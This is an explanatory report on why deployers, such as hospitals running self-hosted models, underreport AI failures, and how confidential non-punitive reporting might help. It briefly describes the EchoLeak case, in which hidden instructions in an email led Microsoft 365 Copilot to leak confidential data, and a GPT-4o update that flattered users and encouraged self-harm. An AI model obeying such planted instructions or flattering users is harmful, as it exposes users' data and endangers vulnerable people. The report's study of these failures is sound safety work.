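# Why Customers Underreport AI Incidents, and Confidential Non-Punitive Reporting as a Remedy

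## What developers cannot see when customers run AI themselves

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and sending the record to someone who can act on it. Other industries have done this for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine of them in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and notes that nobody had yet set up such reporting for AI on a wide scale.

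Developers have the most difficulty learning about a model's failures when another organisation, such as a bank, ministry or hospital, deploys it. The developer trained the model and can change later versions, but it can correct a fault only if it hears about it, and the deployer often has reasons to keep quiet. One proposed remedy borrows from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots and other aviation workers report safety problems to NASA in confidence and with some protection from penalties. How much a developer needs such reports depends first on where its model runs.

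### Hosted and self-hosted models

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so requests and answers pass through them and leave a record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what a full activity log contains: the prompts, any web pages or documents the model was given, its written reasoning, its answers and actions, and the timestamps and identifiers that link these together. As of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. A user who complained to OpenAI could attach a conversation ID, which the company could use to find the log. Developers also search the traffic themselves. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of monitoring, from filters that screen prompts and answers in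 real time to periodic reviews of stored logs.

A developer that hosts its model can also repair it for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall those copies.

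Developers can also lack records of how customers use hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers "zero data retention", under which the company by default stores nothing the customer sends or receives. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that this may make a thorough investigation impossible.

In a self-hosted deployment, the developer receives no logs by default. The deployer runs the weights, usually those of an open-weight model, on machines it controls, often to keep its data in-house. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count this among the benefits of open weights, along with being able to use the model where the internet connection is poor. The framework is a joint product of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Although Z.AI releases open-weight models itself, Tse and colleagues acknowledge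 that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no central point from which to observe how they use, adapt or pass on the model. They suggest indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models or technical checks on modified versions posted on public sites, but concede that these do not fully make up for this lack of visibility. Such signals are also better suited to detecting deliberate misuse than an honest error inside a private system.

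Developers then depend on deployers' willingness to send them information. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, quotes an earlier study of developers' transparency on this point. According to that study, developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use or gets the information from its own customer, and then shares it. Logs may contain personal data that the law forbids a deployer to share without consent, and a promise of privacy to a business customer may also prevent sharing. At NIST's workshops, one participant asked how to monitor a model at all on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks, and the report records this as an open question.

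In a hypothetical case, a hospital downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own data, and runs it on its own servers to draft discharge summaries. One draft leaves out a patient's drug allergy. A nurse catches the omission, and nobody is harmed.

The hospital has the patient's record, the prompt, the faulty draft and the exact version of the fine-tuned model, which is everything an investigator would want. The developer has none of it and does not know that anything happened. The hospital cannot easily tell whether the fault came from its own fine-tuning or from the original weights. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training. That research concerned safeguards, not clinical accuracy, but it gives the hospital some reason to suspect its own fine-tuning. If the fault lies in the original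 weights, other hospitals that built on them may have it too, and a corrected version would help only those that installed it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while an open-weight developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt one.

### What people notice and monitors miss

Even a host that has the logs learns of many failures because a person complains. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's records of incidents in its generative AI services, including the one that offers OpenAI's models to businesses, from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of these incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7% of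 incidents.

Part of the difference is that the generative AI services were newer. 45.9% of them were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct ones for every 100 incidents that monitors caught, compared with 74 elsewhere. Some failures are also harder for monitors to detect. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, but a call that returns a fluent, wrong answer doesn't count as a failure. Chen and colleagues call this category "invalid inference" and observe that users are often the ones who report it. The hospital's dropped allergy is an example, because the software ran normally but produced a dangerous summary.

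Microsoft had both monitors and complaints, and still depended on people for more than a third of the problems it found. A modest inference is that a developer whose model runs on a hospital's servers, without such monitors, learns of problems only from people who take the trouble to report them.

The study counts only detected incidents, so the 38.3% that humans detected cannot be used to estimate what share of failures in self-hosted models people would notice, or how many would stay hidden. Those humans include engineers as well as customers. Among the high-severity incidents that the team read closely, 49.8% were degraded performance and 35.7% were failed deployments, which a self-hosting deployer would usually see and fix without the developer's help. Only 14.5% were invalid outputs. All the data come from one company and end in early 2024, and the human share may well have fallen as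 monitoring matured.

Relying on human reports may slow the resolution of incidents. In the study, Microsoft's engineers took longer to resolve incidents that people reported than those that monitors caught. A monitor's ticket often included the name of the failing service, diagnostic data and a link to a repair guide, all of which a person's complaint may lack.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

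Whether the hospital has had an "incident" depends on the definition. In Wei and Heim's sequence, a hazard is a condition of the system, here the model's tendency to omit allergies. Use in the real world exposes the hazard, and an event may follow. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss, and one that caused harm is a harm event. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both, and this report does the same from here on.

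The OECD, an intergovernmental body that many governments look to for shared definitions, distinguishes actual harms ("AI incidents") from potential dangers ("AI hazards") in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. Its definition of a hazard is broader than Wei and Heim's because it includes events, such as near misses, as well as conditions. Sidhu and colleagues compare several definitions from public databases and laws. The last column below applies each definition to the nurse's catch.

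| Source of the definition | What it covers | The dropped allergy, caught in time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public collection | Alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | An incident |
| OECD | Events that lead to listed kinds of harm | A hazard, not an incident |
| AIAAIC Repository, a public collection | Sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm | Nothing, as long as the hospital keeps it private |
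| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, and other realised harms | Outside the definition |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Catastrophic harms and certain losses of control or security at frontier developers | Outside the definition |

Whether a scheme collects near misses matters because they are probably most of the evidence. Wei and Heim cite a study of hospital reports in which 82% of safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Both figures come from medicine, and Wei and Heim say only that AI near misses may prove as valuable if the proportions are similar. A scheme that covered only harm to patients would miss the error the nurse caught, though the fault in the model is the same whether or not a patient is hurt. Mature high-risk industries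 routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Anonymity, confidentiality, immunity and privilege

Four words are used to describe the protection a scheme would offer if the nurse or the hospital is willing to report. They mean quite different things, but people use them almost interchangeably.

The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows and promises not to tell. Anonymity is in one respect the stronger protection, but Wei and Heim warn that it may make follow-up difficult or impossible. The recipient of a confidential report can call the nurse and ask which version of the model wrote the draft. A confidential scheme can recover some of the lost protection through de-identification, which means removing details that would show who reported or where the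 event took place before anyone else reads the report.

Immunity is a promise by an authority not to impose a given penalty on someone who reports. For example, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, is not allowed to use ASRS reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. Such a promise binds the authority that makes it but does not necessarily stop others from suing. A scheme is "non-punitive" if, within stated limits, reporting does not expose the reporter to a penalty. A hospital's lawyer will want to check those limits before the hospital reports.

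Privilege is a legal rule that prevents others from demanding a document or statement, or from using it as evidence in court. A hospital could send a confidential report, receive full immunity from its regulator, and still see the report appear in a patient's lawsuit because no privilege covered it. Privilege, in turn, does little to help a nurse whose manager resents the report and knows the nurse wrote it.

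### Why public incident databases do not fill the gap

Anyone can already search public collections of AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. The totals differ so much partly because the two collections use different methods. Volunteers submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, and 123 named contributors account for 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles, and it may record one event twice if the articles appear more than four days apart.

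Both draw mainly on the news, and the hospital's near miss is not newsworthy. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an event must pass through before it enters a public database. Someone must detect the failure, as the nurse did with the dropped allergy. Someone must recognise it as a failure of the AI and not, say, a clerical slip. A record must exist and survive. The record must then reach a person who will report it outside the hospital, and the case most likely ends at this step. Even if it went further, it would still have to be picked up by a database and judged to fit the definition.

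The result is a skewed sample. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that reports in the AI Incident Database come almost exclusively from English-language media, and they caution that such data reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, also relies on media coverage, which it says over-represents large, English-speaking companies. Technical failures that kill nobody are probably the most underrepresented, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which also notes that a report can take months to enter a database. The collections are still useful, and Mengesha and colleagues treat their counts as a floor, since the true amount of harm cannot be lower than what is on record.

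For a developer trying to repair a model, though, the lack of detail in each entry is a worse problem than the number of entries. Ezell and colleagues point out that the main databases do not contain activity logs, system details or information about the tools an AI agent used. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that became public in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, and the public notices describe what happened. An investigator would also need the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences to establish why the model followed the instructions. Microsoft runs Copilot and could look for these records in its own systems. The developer of the hospital's model would first have to learn that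 an incident had occurred, and then ask the hospital for them.

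## Measuring how many AI failures go unreported

Most of the obstacles that keep a failure out of public databases also keep it from the developer. Four stages matter for measurement: noticing the failure, recognising that the AI caused it, reporting it inside the hospital and reporting it outside. If half of the failures reaching each stage made it through, only one in 16, about 6%, would reach the developer. These rates are invented, but they show why a figure for "underreporting" means little unless readers know which stages it covers.

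| Stage | The dropped allergy | How an investigator could measure the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The nurse compares the draft with the patient's chart | Have clinicians check a random sample of drafts |
| Recognised as the AI's | The nurse blames the model and not a colleague's typing | Ask staff what they thought had caused the errors found in the check |
| Reported inside | The nurse files an incident report | Look for the same errors in the hospital's incident system |
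| Reported outside | The hospital tells the developer or another body | Compare the hospital's own reports with those the recipient has |

For AI, the direct evidence comes mostly from surveys and public records, which cover only parts of this sequence.

### What companies admit in surveys

The most direct figure comes from a survey of 250 IT and security leaders by HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security products. Of those surveyed, 53% admitted that they had not reported an AI breach because they feared backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. The survey also found that 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI breach in the previous 12 months.

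The 31% figure concerns the first stage, noticing. The 53% figure probably concerns the last, but HiddenLayer's announcement only paraphrases the question and does not specify who should have received the withheld reports. The 53% also counts people who have withheld a report, not breaches that went unreported, so someone who kept quiet about one breach in 20 counts the same as someone who kept quiet about all of them.

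HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in alarming results, but respondents may be reluctant to admit concealing incidents, which would make the figure too low.

A breach also differs from a safety failure. Respondents most often cited malware hidden in public collections of models and code as the source of AI breaches (35%). The hospital's dropped allergy involved no attacker, and a security team might never hear of it. Even for security problems, it may be unclear who inside the organisation should receive a report, since 73% of respondents described internal conflict over who owns AI security controls.

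VikingCloud, another security company, surveyed security leaders about the third stage, though for cyber incidents in general. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that 48% of 200 security leaders in the US, the UK and Ireland had not told their executives or board about a "material" incident in the past year. Many cited fear of the consequences. Scott Kimpel, a lawyer the publication consulted, objected that the survey did not define "material" and that many companies' response plans call for telling the board only in very limited circumstances. Some of the 48% may simply have followed those plans.

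Both surveys suggest that keeping quiet is common among people responsible for security. Neither gives the share of incidents that they kept quiet about.

### What companies disclose about incidents already in the news

*Whose Risks Count?* draws on 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. The researchers searched the records of the US securities regulator, the SEC, for the companies involved. Companies registered with the SEC must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had a company's filings from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company didn't mention that type of risk in either filing. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

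The 1.7% figure covers only what companies tell investors about incidents already on public record, so it is not the share of all AI failures that companies report. Somebody had already noticed each of the 1,901 incidents and attributed it to AI, and the figure excludes failures that never reached the public record. A company could have privately given the developer a full account and still be counted as not reporting. A hospital with perfect internal reporting would have no reason to mention a corrected discharge summary to investors.

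The study gives better evidence that companies disclose general AI risks more readily than they report specific incidents. The share of incidents whose risk type companies did not disclose fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so companies have become much more willing to name AI risks in general terms. But of the 845 incidents whose risk type a company had disclosed both before and after the incident, companies reported only ten.

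Deployers also disclosed risks less often than developers. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents in which they provided the AI system, but for 24% of those in which they only deployed it. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, so the gap need not reflect concealment. The study also does not cover most deployers, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC.

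### Checking hospital reports against patient records

Medicine has a stronger method, in which outsiders find failures and then check whether staff reported them. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), used this method. The office randomly sampled 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, who had left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the records, then physicians examined 420 cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

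HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether each event was in their incident reporting systems. All 189 hospitals that responded had such a system. They answered for 293 events, of which 40 (14%) were in the systems. More serious harm did not seem to make reporting more likely, as staff had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability.

A promise of protection does little for people who do not realise that they have anything to report. According to hospital administrators, staff probably had not seen 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. If staff had reported all of that second group, the reporting rate would have risen from 14% to only 38%.

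That conclusion depends on administrators' guesses about what their staff were thinking, and administrators may find confusion easier to admit than fear. One detail supports those guesses, though. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, and safety training often covered falls, but they had reported only one of 17 events involving catheters, which are a common source of harm.

The 14% could be too low, because the hospitals answered two years later and may have held back sensitive documents. The method also misses harm that left no evidence in the patient's record. The study did not cover near misses, so it would not have counted the nurse's catch.

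HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, found that hospitals had missed 49% of harm events, compared with 86% in the earlier study. HHS OIG could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, so they had definitely captured about 35% (94 of 266 events). Reporting by staff may have improved less than the comparison with the earlier study suggests, because the new study also counted other surveillance systems. Hospitals most often caught events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

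A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), followed those 94 events to the last stage, reporting outside the hospital. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the events, and hospitals reported five of those. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. Altogether, 12 of the 266 events (less than 5%) are known to have been reported outside the hospital.

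Fifteen events are too few for a reliable national rate, and HHS OIG counted "don't know" as not reported. But two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths, so a legal duty to report did not guarantee a report. Some staff had wrongly concluded that an event did not meet the reporting criteria. Even conspicuous events may not be reported outside the facility. In a 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page, nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay.

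The memo's count also leaves out incident reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations for analysis, because federal law protects that information. Evaluators of a confidential scheme for AI will face the same difficulty. If outsiders cannot see the scheme's reports, a deployer that reports faithfully may look the same to them as one that stays silent.

AI failures may be even harder to recognise as reportable. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve international attention and applies them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear. They caught harms that built up from many minor events only when the assessor first grouped the events by root cause. California's SB 53 has no provision for such grouping, and the EU's AI Act does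 not put it into practice.

The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. A missing allergy that a nurse corrects in a minute looks trivial, and the hospital cannot know that 50 other nurses have corrected the same omission. Gomez and colleagues' ten cases were all known in advance, so they cannot show how often such failures go unreported. They do suggest that many would go unreported because people would not recognize them as failures, and so would never decide whether to report them.

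### Why reporting of bird strikes is more complete

Aviation seems to capture a much larger share of at least one kind of event. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study by Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife specialist, which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reaching the FAA's reporting systems. However, *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* (AviationPros, 2015) cites a report Dolbeer published the same year that puts the share at 47% of strikes from 2009 to 2013, up from 42% in the previous five years. One figure may cover only commercial aircraft and the other all civil aircraft, but this is a guess. Until someone reconciles them, the 91% is best treated as the upper end of a wide range.

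Even 47% would be well above the 14% that hospital staff reported in 2008. A bird strike is easier to recognise, since it often leaves remains or a dent, and few people would blame the pilot. It also has more potential witnesses than the dropped allergy, which had only one. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and airport staff can all report a strike, and Wei and Heim note that at least ten systems besides the main one contributed reports. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that somebody else had also filed.

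### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

When two sources cover the same events, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many events both missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check what proportion of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the hospital's staff report 40 AI failures in a year. Separately, a team reviews the model's logs for that year and finds 60 failures, 12 of which staff had also reported. Staff therefore reported 12 of the 60 failures that the reviewers found, or 20%. If those 60 are typical of all failures, staff reported about 20% of the total, and their 40 reports imply a total of 200:

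estimated total = staff reports × log-review findings / overlap = 40 × 60 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different failures (40 + 60 − 12), so an estimated 112 are on neither. HHS OIG's 14%, like the 20% here, is the share of independently discovered events that staff had reported.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, so that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. But the nurse and the log reviewer are both more likely to notice an obvious failure, and both may miss a subtle error in a fluent summary. The overlap then consists mostly of obvious failures and is too large, which makes the estimated total too low.

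Suppose, as an extreme case, that there were another 100 failures that neither staff nor reviewers could have recognised. The lists would still contain 40 and 60 failures, with 12 on both, and the formula would still give 200. But the true total would be 300, so staff would have reported 13% of failures, not 20%. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, but a third source that works differently might, such as a pharmacist who compares discharge summaries with prescriptions.

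The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap shrinks if reviewers skip conversations that staff have already reported or fail to realise that a staff report and a log entry describe the same failure. Small numbers add further uncertainty. An overlap of eight would give an estimate of 300, and an overlap of 16 would give 150, so the hospital should treat 200 as a rough figure.

In a self-hosted deployment, normally only the deployer can do this, because it holds the logs. The deployer could give the developer the three counts without sharing any patient data. The developer would then know roughly how many failures went unreported, though not what had gone wrong.

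### Why a rising count can be good news

A count of reports depends on how many failures occur and how many of them people report. In HHS OIG's 2012 study, ten of the 34 administrators interviewed said their own data could be hard to interpret for this reason. More reports of one type of event could mean more such events or better reporting.

Reports can rise because reporting becomes more complete, not because incidents become more frequent, as the long record of bird strikes suggests. According to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025), reported strikes at airports certificated for passenger service rose from 12.70 per 100,000 aircraft movements in 2000 to 41.29 in 2024. The rate of damaging strikes hardly changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. The average body mass of reported birds fell by 64%, which the FAA takes as a sign that people had started to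 document small birds that rarely damage an aircraft.

Better reporting is probably not the whole explanation. Populations of many large birds grew over the period, and the FAA credits wildlife control at airports with holding down the damage. At the smaller airports that serve private flying, damaging strikes rose by 77% while reported strikes nearly quadrupled, so the danger there seems to have grown along with the reporting. Damaging strikes are a useful comparison because people are less likely to overlook a damaged engine than a dead sparrow. An AI reporting scheme could similarly track serious harm separately from near misses, although the hospital studies show that even deaths can go unreported.

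More reports are not always more useful. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, has published an argument that hospitals should concentrate on capturing priority events, because many reports repeat what is already known. A developer would probably learn more from the first clear report of an AI system omitting a patient's allergy than from the fiftieth, unless it needed to know how widespread the fault was.

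Suppose the hospital promises not to punish staff who report AI failures, and the number of reports doubles the next year, from 40 to 80. The hospital repeats the log review with the same effort and again finds 60 failures, but this time staff had reported 24 of them. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 24 = 200, as before, and staff now report 40% of failures instead of 20%. If the reviewers had instead found 120 failures, 24 of them reported by staff, the estimate would have been 400. The model would be failing twice as often, and staff would be no more willing to report than before the promise.

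## Why a deployer keeps a failure to itself

A promise not to punish staff can increase reporting only if fear of punishment was keeping them quiet. A hospital might also stay silent because its lawyer advised it to, or because nobody answered its last report. These causes need different remedies, so anyone designing a reporting scheme has to work out which apply.

### When reporting pays

Suppose the hospital knows that its model sometimes omits allergies, and is deciding whether to tell the developer. Leaving duty and conscience aside, reporting pays if

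r × L > c + p × D

Here r is how much the report would reduce the chance of a repeat, and L is the hospital's loss if one happens. On the other side, c is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that somebody uses the report against the hospital, and D is the damage if they do.

Suppose, using invented values, that a report would lead to a repair that lowers the chance of a serious repeat from 8% to 3%, so r is 0.05. If a repeat would cost $2 million, the report is worth $100,000 to the hospital. Preparing it costs $10,000, which leaves $90,000 to weigh against the risk. If D is also $2 million, reporting pays only if p is below 90,000 / 2,000,000, or 4.5%.

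r and D include only what the report itself changes. If a patient's family already knows about an error and will sue anyway, D includes only the extra damage the report would do in court. If the hospital can make a repeat less likely without the developer's help, by checking each summary against the patient's allergy list, r is smaller.

A deployer deciding whether to report a failure does not count the benefits to other deployers. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same model and a repair is worth $100,000 to each of them, or $5 million in total. If p is 10%, the first hospital expects a report to cost it $210,000 and earn it only $100,000. It therefore stays silent, even though the report would have given the hospitals as a group a net gain of $4.79 million.

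The rule treats the hospital as one person who knows all the values. In practice, a nurse, a manager and a lawyer may each make a rough judgement of this kind, weighing different drawbacks and benefits, and any of them can stop the report.

### Embarrassment for an employee, a manager and a firm

The nurse who caught the missing allergy can report it with little embarrassment, but a doctor who signed an earlier summary without reading it would have to admit that oversight to report the model's error. The doctor also gains almost nothing from a repair, which benefits the hospital and its patients, so even a small chance of humiliation can outweigh the doctor's reason to report. If an investigator finds that staff often report errors they caught but almost never report errors they let through, embarrassment or fear of blame is a better explanation than lack of time, which would reduce both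 kinds of report.

A manager who chose the model may worry that its failures will make the purchase look bad. But a manager can also benefit from a failure. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a study of how companies respond to cyberattacks, quotes an investigator who said that IT directors can use a written report on an attack to win resources. A head of IT who had warned against the model therefore has a reason to pass on the nurse's report, while the executive who bought the model has a reason to hide the report. A set of staff reports that one manager has closed as "user error" is a sign of concealment, especially if that manager sponsored the purchase.

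A firm mainly worries about what outsiders will think. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a company that has been attacked may keep quiet for fear that its sales or share price will fall. A company that discloses a failure may also look worse than competitors that had similar failures and said nothing. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, describe this as a collective action problem, because a developer has less reason to share its incidents if it cannot trust its competitors to share theirs. They were writing about developers, but a hospital that was alone in admitting to AI errors would face the same comparison with nearby hospitals.

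A firm in this position may investigate thoroughly and share the findings freely among its staff, but release nothing without its communications office's approval. A confidential scheme should make such a firm more willing to report, because the public never learns its name. It helps the doctor much less, because the doctor's manager may read the report before it is submitted.

### Liability and lawyers' advice

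If a patient is harmed and sues, a report to the developer could become a written admission that the hospital knew its model was dangerous. The best evidence on how organisations respond to this risk comes from cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. *Lessons Lost* uses the same interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

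In the United States, privilege can cover a lawyer's communications with consultants hired to help the lawyer give legal advice. A related rule protects documents prepared in expectation of a lawsuit. After a cyberattack, companies therefore often have their lawyers hire and direct the technical investigators. Insurance encourages this arrangement. Woods and colleagues found that policyholders are told to call their insurer's hotline first, and that a law firm typically answers.

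The lawyers then limit what the investigators write down. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 23 lawyers about this. None always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". When lawyers allowed a report, they edited it closely. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a particular server described as vulnerable in the report.

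This caution increased after US courts refused in 2020 to protect certain investigators' reports, including one about a breach at the bank Capital One. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now did not. That is one person's recollection, but investigators also said they were writing fewer reports. In terms of the rule, the courts raised p, and lawyers responded by reducing the written evidence that could be found.

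Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One warned that a report might list nine repairs, the client might make only three, and a later attack might succeed because of one of the other six. A report of a near miss could create a similar problem for the hospital. Nobody can sue over an allergy that the nurse caught in time, but if a later patient is harmed, the report would show that the hospital already knew about the fault.

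Most of the lawyers also believed that sending documents to others could forfeit the documents' legal protection. They preferred to answer insurers' and regulators' questions orally, and they often gave business partners only brief factual updates. Lawyers would probably treat an AI developer the same way. A phone call reporting that the model left out an allergy would alert the developer to the problem but would not supply the prompt, the log or the model version.

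Some lawyers also doubted that information would stay with the agency that received it. One said that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, often asked for anything a company had given to another part of government. Wei and Heim similarly note that the prospect of a fine may deter organisations that have something to report from voluntarily telling a regulator.

The actual risk may be smaller than this behaviour suggests. Schwarcz and colleagues cite studies showing that the vast majority of cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and that few of the lawsuits reach the stage where a company must hand over documents. They suspect that some law firms stress confidentiality partly because it keeps them in charge of the response. A simpler explanation is that a lawyer takes the blame if a report surfaces in court but gets no credit if the report prevents an accident.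 In either case, the hospital acts on the risk its lawyer describes. The low rate of lawsuits after cyber incidents may, however, be a poor guide to cases where an AI system has injured a patient, who has an obvious reason to sue.

Interviewees disagreed about how much harm the secrecy does. Some saw no effect on investigations, and most of the lawyers did not think clients were less likely to follow oral advice. Woods and colleagues caution that interviewees had an interest in defending their own profession, and that the interviews could not establish the effect on security. Lawyers seem to be less central outside the US, though Woods and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence from there. *Cyber Incident Response*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for breached companies, still suggests hiring investigators through a lawyer to help preserve privilege.

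An investigator can tell from the paperwork when liability is the cause. The lawyer, not the IT department, has hired the experts, and the contract describes their work as support for legal advice. Their findings exist only in a draft or in people's memories of a call, and there is no written list of repairs. Liability is also a likely reason if a hospital has thorough written reports on harmless failures but none on serious ones. One lawyer ordered full reports only when an attack had affected nobody and stolen no personal information that the company would have to disclose.

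Reporting a failure can also carry legal risk. The Congressional Research Service lists fear of breaking privacy or antitrust law among the reasons companies do not share information about attacks. The hospital's prompt contains a patient's medical record, so its lawyer might object to sending the prompt even if nobody could sue over the error. A hospital with only this concern should be willing to report once it has removed the patient's data.

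### Competitive secrecy

To reproduce a failure, a developer would want the prompt, the output and perhaps the fine-tuned weights. The deployer may want to keep these from competitors. A bank's prompt might contain its lending rules, and its fine-tuning data might include years of loan decisions.

Owners of AI systems often keep both the model and the data confidential, which makes a flaw hard to share or reproduce. Ordinary software presents less of a problem because, as Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position*, a researcher can share and inspect the flawed part of a program without revealing the rest. Agents, which carry out many steps on their own, require more disclosure than other AI systems. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain, including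 the agent's memory, its messages, and the tools and data it could use. If a company has handed much of its work to agents, such a report could reveal in detail how the business runs. The experts also warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

A deployer may want to hide that it uses AI at all. A law firm, for example, might not want its clients to learn that a model drafts their contracts. Leaving the firm's name off the report helps, but readers may still identify the firm if its use of AI is unusual.

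A company may stop reporting to a scheme that it suspects of leaking information. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a dispute between Next Generation Software Services and CERT, a US government-sponsored centre that collected reports of security flaws. In 2003, the company claimed that CERT had given third parties, including potential competitors, information about flaws the company had reported. The company cut its ties with CERT.

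In the rule, secrecy raises c because staff must remove sensitive details before sending the report. It also raises p and D because a competitor might use any details staff leave in. Removing the prompt can also lower r because the developer has less information to work with.

A deployer with this worry may describe the symptoms in writing but withhold the prompt, or offer an invented example that triggers the same error. It may also be more open with a regulator than with a developer that supplies its competitors. A deployer that mainly fears a lawsuit is more likely to discuss the details by phone and refuse to write them down.

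### Waiting for someone else to report

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses a mathematical model to show why companies may not share security information even when all of them would gain from it. In the model, two firms each spend money on security, and each can share some of what it learns. If one firm shares half of its information, the other benefits as if it had spent an extra amount equal to half of the first firm's security budget. The firms first choose how much to share. Each then sees the other's choice and decides how much to spend.

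In the simplest version of the model, suppose each firm wants the level of protection that $100,000 would buy.

| Who shares half of their information | Firm A spends | Firm B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | $66,667 | $66,667 |
| Only B | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Firms A and B both save money if both share, but A saves more if only B shares. When A shares, B can cut its security spending, and B then has less information to share with A. Gordon and colleagues prove that if firms choose freely, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone) is for both to share nothing.

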